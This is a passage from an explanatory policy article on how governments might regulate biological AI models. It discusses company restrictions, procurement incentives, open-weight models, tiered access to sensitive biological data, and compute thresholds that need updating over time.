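Without such rules, much depends on companies' choices. Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer protein design and some other biology research functions for general use in its most capable model, as Axios reported. Casagrande warned at Brookings that a competitor could skip such safety work and sell a model that was nearly as good. He suggested that the US government buy only from AI companies that can show their models are relatively safe. This would give large companies a reason to comply but would have little effect on a university group that gives its model away.

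These rules are hardest to apply to open models. Once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy the model, and the developers can't withdraw those copies. Nevo said that most biological AI models are open. Rules that apply before release can help, but only in countries that adopt them.

RAND's approach focuses more on data. Guerra told Axios that governments could pay for large new collections of biological data and let only legitimate scientists use the parts most open to misuse. Researchers worry that this will slow discovery, since biology has long depended on open data. Tiered access, which requires special permission only for the most sensitive data, would limit the slowdown. It can't do much about data already on the internet, so it is most useful for data from future experiments.

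A narrow rule also has to change as the technology does. A threshold based on computing power will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to build them with less of it. Epstein's objection to legislation, that Congress can't be relied on to update it, applies here. Congress could require the tests by law and let an agency set the threshold, a task that would suit the kind of agency he wants. The agency would still need people who understand both biology and AI, and would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire them.
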